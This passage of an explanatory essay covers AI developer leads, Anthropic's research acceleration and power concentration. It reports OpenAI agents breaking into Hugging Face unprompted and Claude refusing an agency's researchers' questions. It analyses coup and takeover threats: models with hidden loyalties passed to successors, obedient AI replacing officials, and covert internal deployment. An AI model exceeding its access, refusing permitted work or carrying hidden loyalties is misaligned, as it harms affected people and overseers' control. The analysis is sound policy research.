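Anthropic's August risk report contained unwelcome news, but the company chose the tests, interpreted the results and redacted the public version. Kwon and Casper note that even confidential summaries for officials can omit the test data, so officials may also have to rely on the company's interpretation.

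Employees are especially valuable because they can contradict the official account. The five-month estimate is tentative and comes from the AI commentator Andrew Curran. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, he wrote that people he knew at AI companies began to change their attitudes in June. Kokotajlo expects companies to divide their most sensitive work among separate teams and to need fewer people as AI takes over research, so fewer employees may know enough to raise an alarm. Legal protection could encourage informed employees to speak up, but it can't help those who never see the evidence.

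Leaks can come before official disclosures, but it is often hard to judge how reliable they are. In late November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he had "specific information" that AI companies were withholding major advances in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. He also took seriously rumours that they had found code-breaking methods that would cause imminent danger, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer*.

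According to Zvi, three US government bodies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity by 4 December. Eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption. This makes the rumours more credible, but the public still doesn't know what the companies' models can break. There may be a good reason for that, since publishing a working attack before people have upgraded could do enormous harm. A government could privately check what the models can break, so official access matters even when public disclosure would be reckless.

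Official inquiries could in principle get much closer to the facts than a journalist can, because some authorities can demand records, but those authorities need to know what to demand. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Officials often have to wait for a leak, an employee or a victim to alert them. After Mills's article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year.

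Questioning a company's leaders may not produce much either. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Congress about the company, he mostly said he didn't know or couldn't recall, according to Zvi. Embedded evaluators could see problems sooner than a congressional committee, and OpenAI has begun to allow some form of embedded evaluation. How much evaluators reduce outsiders' reliance on the company will depend on what they can see and whether they can publish it without the company's permission.

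## Could one developer gain a lead that nobody else can close?

One developer could gain a lasting lead if its rivals took longer to make the same progress and couldn't catch up by copying. AI that speeds up AI research might help a leader stay ahead, but its rivals have such AI too. As of late 2026, the leads that outsiders can measure are still a matter of months.

A developer could hold a lasting lead whether or not it released its best models.

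### How a three-month lead can be worth more each month

Invented numbers can show how much difference it makes that, as Patel observes, a lead of fixed length means more when progress speeds up. Suppose a developer starts at a speed of one unit of progress a month, where a unit is some fixed amount of improvement, and its speed doubles every three months. After t months its speed is 2^(t/3) units a month. Adding up the speed from the start to month t gives its total progress:

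P(t) = (3 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/3) − 1), where ln 2 is about 0.693

A rival follows exactly the same path three months later, so its total is P(t − 3). The gap between them is:

P(t) − P(t − 3) ≈ 2.16 × 2^(t/3)

| Month | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 0 | 4.3 | 3 months |
| 6 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 3 months |
| 9 | 30.3 | 13.0 | 17.3 | 3 months |
| 12 | 64.9 | 30.3 | 34.6 | 3 months |

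The leader is 4.3 units ahead at month 3 and about 35 units ahead at month 12. The rival still reaches every level three months after the leader, but by month 12 it has made less than half as much progress as the leader.

The effect is much weaker if progress accelerates more slowly. If speed doubled once a year, the same three-month lead would grow from 3.3 units at month 3 to 5.5 at month 12.

The lead itself grows only if the rival takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress, and it shrinks if the rival takes less time. The next table shows when different rivals, all starting three months late, would reach the 64.9 units that the leader reached at month 12.

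| What the rival does | When it reaches 64.9 units | Lead at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the leader's path exactly | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Doubles its speed every four months instead of every three | Month 17.5 | 5.5 months |
| Copies some methods and takes a tenth less time over every step | Month 13.8 | 1.8 months |
| Steals the leader's model at month 12 | Month 12 | None |

A rival that depends on copying can't overtake the leader that way, because once it catches up it has nothing left to copy.

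### What could widen a lead

The developer with the best model also has the best automated AI researcher, so its research speeds up first. But in the example, the rival gets the same boost three months later, when its own model reaches the same level. AI R&D automation therefore doesn't lengthen a lead by itself. To lengthen its lead, the leader also has to get more out of a given model than its rival later will, most obviously by running more copies of it on more chips.

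In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. He thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. The speed gain is smaller than the difference in computing power because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If the rival in the example took 1.9 times as long over every step, it would reach the leader's month-12 level almost 14 months after the leader did.

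Profits can pay for that computing power. A company with a better model can earn more, buy more chips and train an even better model. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This loop probably separates the two American companies from their Chinese rivals much more than from each other, since both have very large revenues. It also discourages secrecy somewhat, because a company that stops selling its best model loses some of the income it would have spent on chips.

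A leader may also find it easier to recruit. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He believes this works best for the company in front, but acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field," so a lead can also push rivals to work faster. Recruitment may matter less, and computing power more, as AI does more of the research.

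A developer can protect its lead by keeping its models internal, because rivals then cannot distill them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers what would happen if American companies waited an extra six months to release their models. Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap between American and Chinese models would probably stay about the same and might even widen.

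That argument depends on all the leading American companies delaying together. If Anthropic alone withheld its best model, Chinese companies could still distil OpenAI's, as long as it was about as good. Withholding would protect a sole frontier developer much better, because rivals would have no equally good model to copy.

A leader can also keep its methods secret. In November, Anthropic removed many details from a METR report on how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." If he is right, secrecy could slow both dangerous research and Anthropic's competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell which of these matters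 more to the company.

### What could close a lead

Followers save a lot of work by learning from the leader. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who ride close behind someone else to avoid the wind. Followers read research posts and hear about promising ideas at parties in San Francisco. A researcher who changes jobs can also remember which experiments failed, so the new employer doesn't have to repeat them.

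Shared suppliers also help rivals catch up. Frontier companies pay high prices for the newest datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks on which models practise), but months later the same material often sells more widely for much less. ChinaTalk describes a hypothetical pair of otherwise identical companies, one of which waits and pays a tenth of the price. That company gets the same training results later and can spend the savings on something else.

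Distillation may help Chinese companies even more. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The think tank estimates that unauthorised distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

These figures fit the observed Chinese lag of about seven months quite well. They fit less well if, as ChinaTalk itself suspects, counting unreleased models would add about two months to the lag. A true lag of nine months would be only about four months shorter than the 13, so distillation may be worth less than the think tank supposes. The estimate also rests on little evidence about how much distillation helps.

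American companies have tried to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers. Early evidence from Anthropic suggests that its measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in under 1%.

Hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematical skill better than its coding skill. When a programmer uses Claude to write software, the files it edits and the tests it runs are often on the programmer's own computer. A rival copying the model can collect these actions, check whether the code works and train on the successful examples. In February, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of collecting about 16 million exchanges with its models for copying, and attributed some 13 million of them to MiniMax, which mostly targeted agentic coding.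 In September it attributed another 151 million to Alibaba. Anthropic's counts don't show how much the copying improved anyone's models, but coding is the skill that AI research needs most, so the leader may find it hard to sell that skill without helping rivals acquire it.

Theft could close a lead even faster. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights or research secrets behind it, and says frontier companies aren't on course to keep out a determined state. However, stealing a model doesn't give the thief the leader's chips. If the thief in the example drew level at month 12 but then worked at Parrack's slower speed, taking 1.9 times as long over each research step, it would need 5.7 months to match the leader's next three months of progress. To keep up, it would have to keep stealing or get more computing power. One way to get more, according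 to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, is to rent American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

Leading developers also make mistakes. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed at least one developer, OpenAI, by weeks to months. When the best American developers are only a few months apart, delays that long could change which one is ahead.

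Finally, diminishing returns to research could help rivals by reversing the pattern in the example. If each improvement takes more work than the last and nothing speeds up the research, a three-month lead represents less and less progress. The lead stays at three months if the rival takes just as long to overcome the same difficulties, but it shrinks if the rival overcomes them faster. A follower often can, because it knows that a solution exists and may know roughly what it is.

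### When does acceleration sustain itself?

AI research becomes self-accelerating when each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the extra difficulty of the next one. Suppose a better model makes research 50% faster, but the next improvement of the same size takes 30% more work. That improvement then takes 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or about 87%, as long as the last. If the first took six months and the pattern continues, the following ones take about 5.2, 4.5 and 3.9 months.

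Now suppose that each improvement takes 70% more work than the last. Research still gets 50% faster each time, but the steps take 6, 6.8, 7.7 and 8.7 months, so progress slows down even though AI is helping a great deal.

Progress can also speed up without meeting this condition if companies keep adding people and chips. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites research by Bloom and colleagues, who found that across many industries research effort rose while each unit of effort produced less. The paper adds that progress can still accelerate when more people work in parallel and share their results, as they did after the invention of printing. It therefore sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement, in which each system in a sequence must help make the next comparable improvement possible with fewer resources, or a larger one possible with the same resources.

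*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models several feedback loops at once. The result depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 1% better model raises research output by 0.8%, and that 1% more research output makes the next model 0.9% better. Multiplying the two elasticities gives 0.72, so a 1% improvement in the model leads to a further improvement of 0.72%, then about 0.52%, and the gains gradually fade. If the product were above 1, each round would produce a larger gain than the one before.

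Their calculation, published in September, suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but are getting stronger. They call it a back-of-the-envelope estimate, partly because companies don't share many of the measurements it needs. They also say AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. In that case, a company could have a large lead on some tests and a much smaller one in the rest of the economy.

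The limits on parallel work could be especially important. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that these limits could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated research. In Parrack's figures, 3.5 times the computing power gives 1.9 times the speed. This is close to a square root, so a developer would need about four times the computing power to double its speed. If the same holds for the number of AI researchers, a model that let a company run four times as many of them would double the speed of research, and the acceleration would continue only if the next gain were less than twice as hard.

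Self-sustaining acceleration would not by itself make a lead permanent. Rivals whose acceleration began three months later would stay three months behind, as in the first table, unless the leader used its growing advantage to hold them back. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note its author describes as work in progress, argues that the leader's position would depend on how fast progress was, how long it lasted and how far the leader could advance without outside help. A developer that needed new chips at every step would still depend on suppliers who could also sell to its rivals. One that could make most of its progress by improving software on chips it already owned would be harder to catch. The note also allows that bottlenecks could slow progress and let competitors soon catch up.

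### How much has Anthropic sped up?

The best evidence on acceleration comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

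METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Most of that share came from AI assisting human researchers, and AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

In August, Anthropic said that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's newer finding doesn't directly contradict that statement, because METR compared Anthropic's current speed with its past speed. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would therefore be making it about 1.6 times as fast, or somewhat more, since the old pace already included some help from AI. Even so, METR concluded that Anthropic's public August report "overall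 understates" the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in a May review, which found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and loosely worded survey of staff. In similar informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model in October estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

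The amount of code Anthropic produces is harder to dismiss but difficult to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output doesn't necessarily double a company's speed, because people may still have to wait for experiments or for one another.

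The index has weaknesses too. It covers tasks that a computer or another model can easily grade, and progress may be slower on messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow during the period METR used for comparison. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. Anthropic's index may therefore be a better guide than Epoch's to research ability, but a worse one to general ability.

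The biggest limitation is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on the parts they can't see, although METR doesn't accept payment for its work. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff also hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. This makes wishful interpretation less likely.

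Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review. The data so far cover roughly one doubling of speed. At this stage, a one-off jump to a faster but steady pace at Anthropic could look much the same as the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. Another year of measurements would help distinguish the two, particularly if growth in computing power slowed meanwhile.

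### How far apart are the developers?

METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. If OpenAI has sped up by as much, the gap between the two companies may not have changed.

The American companies look close together, judging by Amodei's estimate and the mid-November scores of their released models. More estimates exist for the gap with China.

| Estimate | How far Chinese models trail American ones |
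|---|---|
| Epoch's average | About 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | About 6.5 months |
| David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser | 6 to 9 months |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| ChinaTalk, with an allowance for unreleased models | About 9 months |

80,000 Hours notes that most of the leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so these figures also give a rough idea of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones.

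The gap may be narrowing, which an average would not show. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. The company was asking for tighter export controls at the time, so it had a reason to stress the danger. NDTV also described the gap as narrowing continuously. If Parrack is right that a Chinese developer does research at about half the speed of an American one, a steady or narrowing gap means either that copying and the other advantages of following are very powerful, or that the difference in speed is too recent to have affected the gap.

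All of these comparisons share a weakness, because public rankings omit internal models. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found Anthropic had two unreleased models newer than Model 2, called Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. Zvi points out that anyone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

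A company could also have an advantage that wouldn't show up in a list of models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, notes that developers can run a model with vastly more computing power than any customer uses, so the same model can achieve much more inside the company.

Even a short hidden lead can matter. At the pace METR estimates for October 2026, a model that Anthropic had kept internal for two months would represent about as much progress as the company used to make in four months.

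## What power would a sole developer have, and over whom?

A lead in AI gives a developer power over other people only if it uses its models against them, sells the models or refuses to sell them. A sole frontier developer could gain economic power over customers, workers and competitors, political power over voters and officials, and coercive power over anyone it could attack. It could have a lot of one kind and little of another. For example, a company might dominate the software industry but be unable to stop the police from carrying out a warrant.

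| Kind of power | How a lead could produce it | Over whom | What the company would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | High prices, control over access, or competition with its own customers | Customers, workers and other firms | Buyers, licences, physical plant and contracts that courts enforce |
| Political | Lobbying, persuasion, or a government's dependence on its models | Voters and officials | A way to reach voters, or agencies that have no other supplier |
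| Coercive | Cyberattacks or better weapons | Companies, armies and states | Targets it can reach, or time to build weapons before anyone stops it |

### Prices, access and customers' markets

A sole frontier developer could charge a customer almost as much as the customer's next-best option would cost. Suppose a job would cost a firm $100,000 with its own staff, or $60,000 with the second-best AI model, including the cost of correcting the model's mistakes. The best model could do it with $5,000 of computing power. If only one developer has the best model, it can charge almost $60,000, but competition between two developers that have it would push the price down towards $5,000.

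Weaker rivals therefore still protect customers, but less as the lead grows. If the second-best model can't do the job, the price can rise to nearly $100,000. It can go higher once the staff who used to do the work have left.

A developer can also refuse to sell a model to some customers, whatever they offer to pay. Anthropic had a good safety reason for limiting Mythos Preview to chosen partners, but the companies it left out couldn't use the model to search their own software for security flaws. Those companies could expect rivals to sell something similar before long, whereas customers refused by a sole developer would have no rivals to wait for.

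A developer that keeps its best model internal could use it to compete with the companies that would have bought it. Stix and colleagues think that a few firms with mostly AI workforces could beat any business that relies on people, in almost any sector. Such a firm could run huge numbers of copies of its AI workers day and night. Unions would have little leverage over a firm with few human employees, and the firm might make decisions faster than regulators could investigate them.

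A sole developer with excellent AI could enter software or financial analysis quickly, but some other sectors would probably take longer, because a drug company needs clinical trials and a mining company needs a mine. The developer would also be competing with the customers who pay for its computing power.

### Influence over voters and governments

Any rich company can lobby, but a large lead in AI gives a developer more money to do it with, and perhaps better advice on which officials to approach and what to say. Persuading the public also requires a way to reach people. A popular chatbot is one way, but a developer that kept its best model internal would have to use advertising, social media or its weaker products.

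A government could also give a company political power without either intending it. Stix and colleagues describe how officials might come to depend on a developer's AI for critical operations. For example, an intelligence agency might start using a model to analyse reports. The model does well, so the agency trains fewer analysts and redesigns its procedures around it. If the developer later changes its terms, the agency has to accept them or lose analysis that its remaining staff can't do. If there were several good suppliers, the agency could switch to another with some disruption.

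Officials might also begin to consult a company's internal models on policy. Stix and colleagues worry that such "oracular" systems could gradually replace democratic institutions as the place where a society makes its decisions, which could happen without anyone breaking a law.

### Cyberattacks and weapons

A sole developer's coercive power would probably begin with cyberattacks, because they don't require a factory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, so a company that set out to attack someone might already be able to do considerable damage. However, taking control of an army would be much harder than breaking into a company that hosts AI models.

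Stix and colleagues suggest that a group with much better AI could hack automated military systems and use them itself. It could also develop new weapons in secret, gradually convert an industrial advantage into military force, or paralyse a government's response before resistance had time to form. A lead in hacking becomes more valuable as armies replace soldiers with drones and other machines that can be hacked.

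### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. They are concerned about heads of state and military officials as well as the leaders of AI companies. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads some power through society. The three authors describe three ways AI could remove that constraint.

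**AI workers loyal to a few leaders.** People who receive an illegal order can refuse it, delay it or tell a journalist. A leader who replaces them with AI that obeys only the leader removes these obstacles. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all 50 go along is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to about 77%. Real people influence one another, so the true figures could differ a lot, but a smaller group is generally easier to keep loyal and quiet.

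Adding more AI workers doesn't restore the lost check, because copies of the same model will usually respond to an order in the same way. Ten thousand copies therefore don't provide 10,000 separate chances of a refusal. If the model reliably refused illegal orders, that consistency might make it a better safeguard than a frightened official, but the people who train the model decide which orders it refuses.

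**Hidden loyalties.** Someone inside a developer could train a model to serve a particular person's interests while it appears to work normally for everyone else. The model might pass ordinary tests because it acts on the loyalty only in rare situations. If the company uses that model to build the next one, the model could pass the loyalty on. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a chief executive might plant such loyalties first in the company's own AI workers and eventually in military systems.

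General release can make this route more dangerous, because a hidden loyalty does the most damage in a model that armies and ministries use. Release also gives outsiders a chance to find the loyalty, though they would have to test a situation in which it shows. With a sole frontier developer, governments would have no equally capable model from an independent company to use as a check.

A few executives or officials might be the only people with access to the best AI for strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking. The power this gave them would depend directly on the developer keeping the model for internal use and on the size of its lead. Exclusive access would give them much less power if rivals could match the model in a month than if it took them years.

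### Power gathered unseen inside a company

Outsiders can often tell when a company is about to make a big advance, because it orders chips and builds data centres. Stix and colleagues worry about progress that comes mainly from better software and needs little new hardware. They suppose that training methods normally become three times as efficient each year, and that AI systems doing research raise this to nine times. The company would then make a normal year's progress in six months, because the square root of nine is three. After a year, it could get the same result with only a third of the computing power outsiders expected it to need.

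In their scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may plan to abuse it from the start, or begin with harmless projects and drift into abuse. The model can write persuasive material, find people's psychological weaknesses and work out complicated schemes. This conspiracy would need far fewer people to carry out instructions than a corporate conspiracy normally does, and those people usually leave a paper trail. Kokotajlo worried that secrecy would leave too few people to check a model, while this scenario is about what those few might do with it.

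The group could hide its research for a long time, but using the results would be harder to hide. A cyberattack has a victim who may report it, as Hugging Face did, and a persuasion campaign has an audience that may notice it. So the group would have to wait until its advantage was large enough to survive discovery, or act so gradually that nobody recognised the pattern. Stix and colleagues give reasons to think this is possible, but no basis for estimating how likely it is.

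### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers who would control the first AGI if one dominant project built it. If the developers can align the AGI, someone has to decide what to align it to. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say wherever the written rules are unclear or need to change. The board would then control the AGI and whatever the AGI built.

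If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. It could also give power back, for example by publishing the model's weights. But the project would decide whether to do that, so everyone else would depend on its goodwill even if it behaved well.

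Forethought calls these examples speculative and its conclusions weakly held. The argument holds only if alignment succeeds and nobody else can catch up. If either condition fails, the result might be a very powerful company or country but not a world government.

Forethought also thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to reach this point, because the company's own government starts with far more force. If a company did, an AGI aligned to its chief executive would probably make that person an autocrat. An AGI aligned to the company's formal governance would be somewhat better, but the chief executive might still outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. If none of that happened, the world would be governed by the largest shareholders, who represent a small fraction of its people.

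### What a company doesn't control

A developer relies on other companies for chips and electricity. It also relies on courts to enforce its contracts and on police to protect its buildings, and its ownership of its computers is a legal right that a state can withdraw. A government that felt threatened could cut off the company's electricity, arrest its executives or take it over. These dependencies make a successful coup by a company much less likely than one would expect from its models' abilities alone.

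These limits are useful only if someone recognises the danger in time and is willing to act. Officials might hesitate to shut down a company whose models run their agencies. A chip supplier has little leverage over a company that progresses by improving software on chips it already has. If the models could also defend the company's systems and win over officials, the government might have only a short time between understanding the threat and losing the ability to stop it.

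Employees and directors could act sooner because they are closer to the work, and Mills's sources show that people around AI companies sometimes speak up. But employees become a weaker check as the company needs fewer of them, and some boards are weaker than others. Anthropic's founders, for example, could outvote its other shareholders on key matters if they agreed among themselves.

The US government has already shown that it can override a frontier developer. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce reportedly ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. One of the models had been on sale for only three days. Anthropic responded by switching off both for every customer, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. The department lifted the controls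 18 days later.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A longer dispute in 2026 tested whether a developer could set limits on how the military used its model. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

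That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

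Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

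The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other implies that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it, even on unrelated work.

Two courts then reached different conclusions under different laws:

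| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Struck down one designation and the wider ban on contractors | Upheld a second designation, by two votes to one |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes, and the court found none | No, a reasonable fear of unreliability is enough |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism? | Yes, in breach of the First Amendment | The court rejected this claim |

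According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied partly on a fear that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The district court noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix that problem. The government also had evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement in February that the company had never objected to particular operations.

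The appeals court also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence the model. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after delivery, but the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). This is a milder version of the worry about hidden loyalties, and it applies to every developer that supplies an army. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

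Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

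### Who had the stronger position?

Anthropic had very little practical control over the military's use of Claude. Its two limits on that use existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see what the military did with the model. It could refuse to sign a new contract, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

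The department could accept that refusal because it had alternatives. By 1 May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue the company reported in February.

The wider exclusion was a bigger threat, because contractors might drop Claude to protect their own military business. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in sales, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that no court has confirmed that estimate. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion in its public share sale in November, while the exclusion was in force. Some of the publicity helped, since Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's American store the day after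 Trump's order.

Both sides could walk away because several companies had models good enough for the job. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, Hegseth could not have pointed to other suppliers. The department would have had to accept Anthropic's limits, use a much worse model or force the company to cooperate. The threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests it would have considered the last option. A monopoly might therefore give a company more bargaining power and the state a stronger reason to take it over.

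An unusually capable model seems to have given Anthropic some leverage already, even while the company had close rivals. In August the district court found that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, despite the designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials cited the Pentagon's interest in the model as evidence of the harm the exclusion could do.

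People also disagree about which side should have won. Thayer (2026), in the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a serious objection, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders. The 17 officials feared the opposite abuse, that any administration could now punish a company that fell out of favour. They also warned that developers would stop adopting safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to exclusion. Anthropic's two limits were narrow and public, so they are weak evidence of a company trying to govern. A sole developer could impose much broader conditions on a government that had no other supplier.

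### When the state takes over

If a state takes over a dangerous company, whoever directs the project gains the power that made the company dangerous, which is its models and the ability to replace people with them. Stix and colleagues say that many of their concerns about internal deployment would remain if a company merged with a government project or came under partial state control.

In some ways the danger would be greater if a government controlled the AI. A company that wanted to seize power would have to overcome the police, the army and the courts, but a head of state already commands the police and the army. AI that obeyed the head of state could also replace the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an unlawful order. But a democratic government faces elections, a legislature and judges. The California ruling shows that a court can stop a government from punishing a developer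 for its opinions, though the appeals court gave the government much more latitude on national security.

Forethought prefers a government-led project to a private one, because democratic government is at least a tested way to control political power. It also expects a government to step in anyway once a company becomes powerful enough, and thinks a hasty takeover would leave no time to involve other countries.

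Its preferred project would belong to several democracies, so that if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it. They would hold fixed, weighted votes under a temporary agreement and renegotiate it after a set number of years. Fixed votes would prevent a country from gaining control by rapidly increasing its population, as AI might allow if digital minds counted as citizens. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, partly to discourage them from attacking or stealing the AI models' weights.

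Forethought argues that other countries might restrain a single nation's project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips, and demand access to the weights in return. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be much harder to pressure in this way. Its members could check one another, but if they failed to, the rest of the world would have fewer means of stopping them.

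## Would one developer be safer than several?

A coalition of democracies that built the only AGI would still have a monopoly. People who favour a single project usually accept some concentration of power because they think a race between several developers is worse.

A developer without a domestic rival can slow down when its tests turn up something worrying. Having one developer also means there is only one set of weights to guard and one project that can make a disastrous mistake. With several developers, one bad decision or one corrupt leader doesn't determine the whole outcome. Rivals have reasons to expose each other's faults, and no single developer controls the most powerful technology. These arguments apply whether developers sell their best models or keep them internal.

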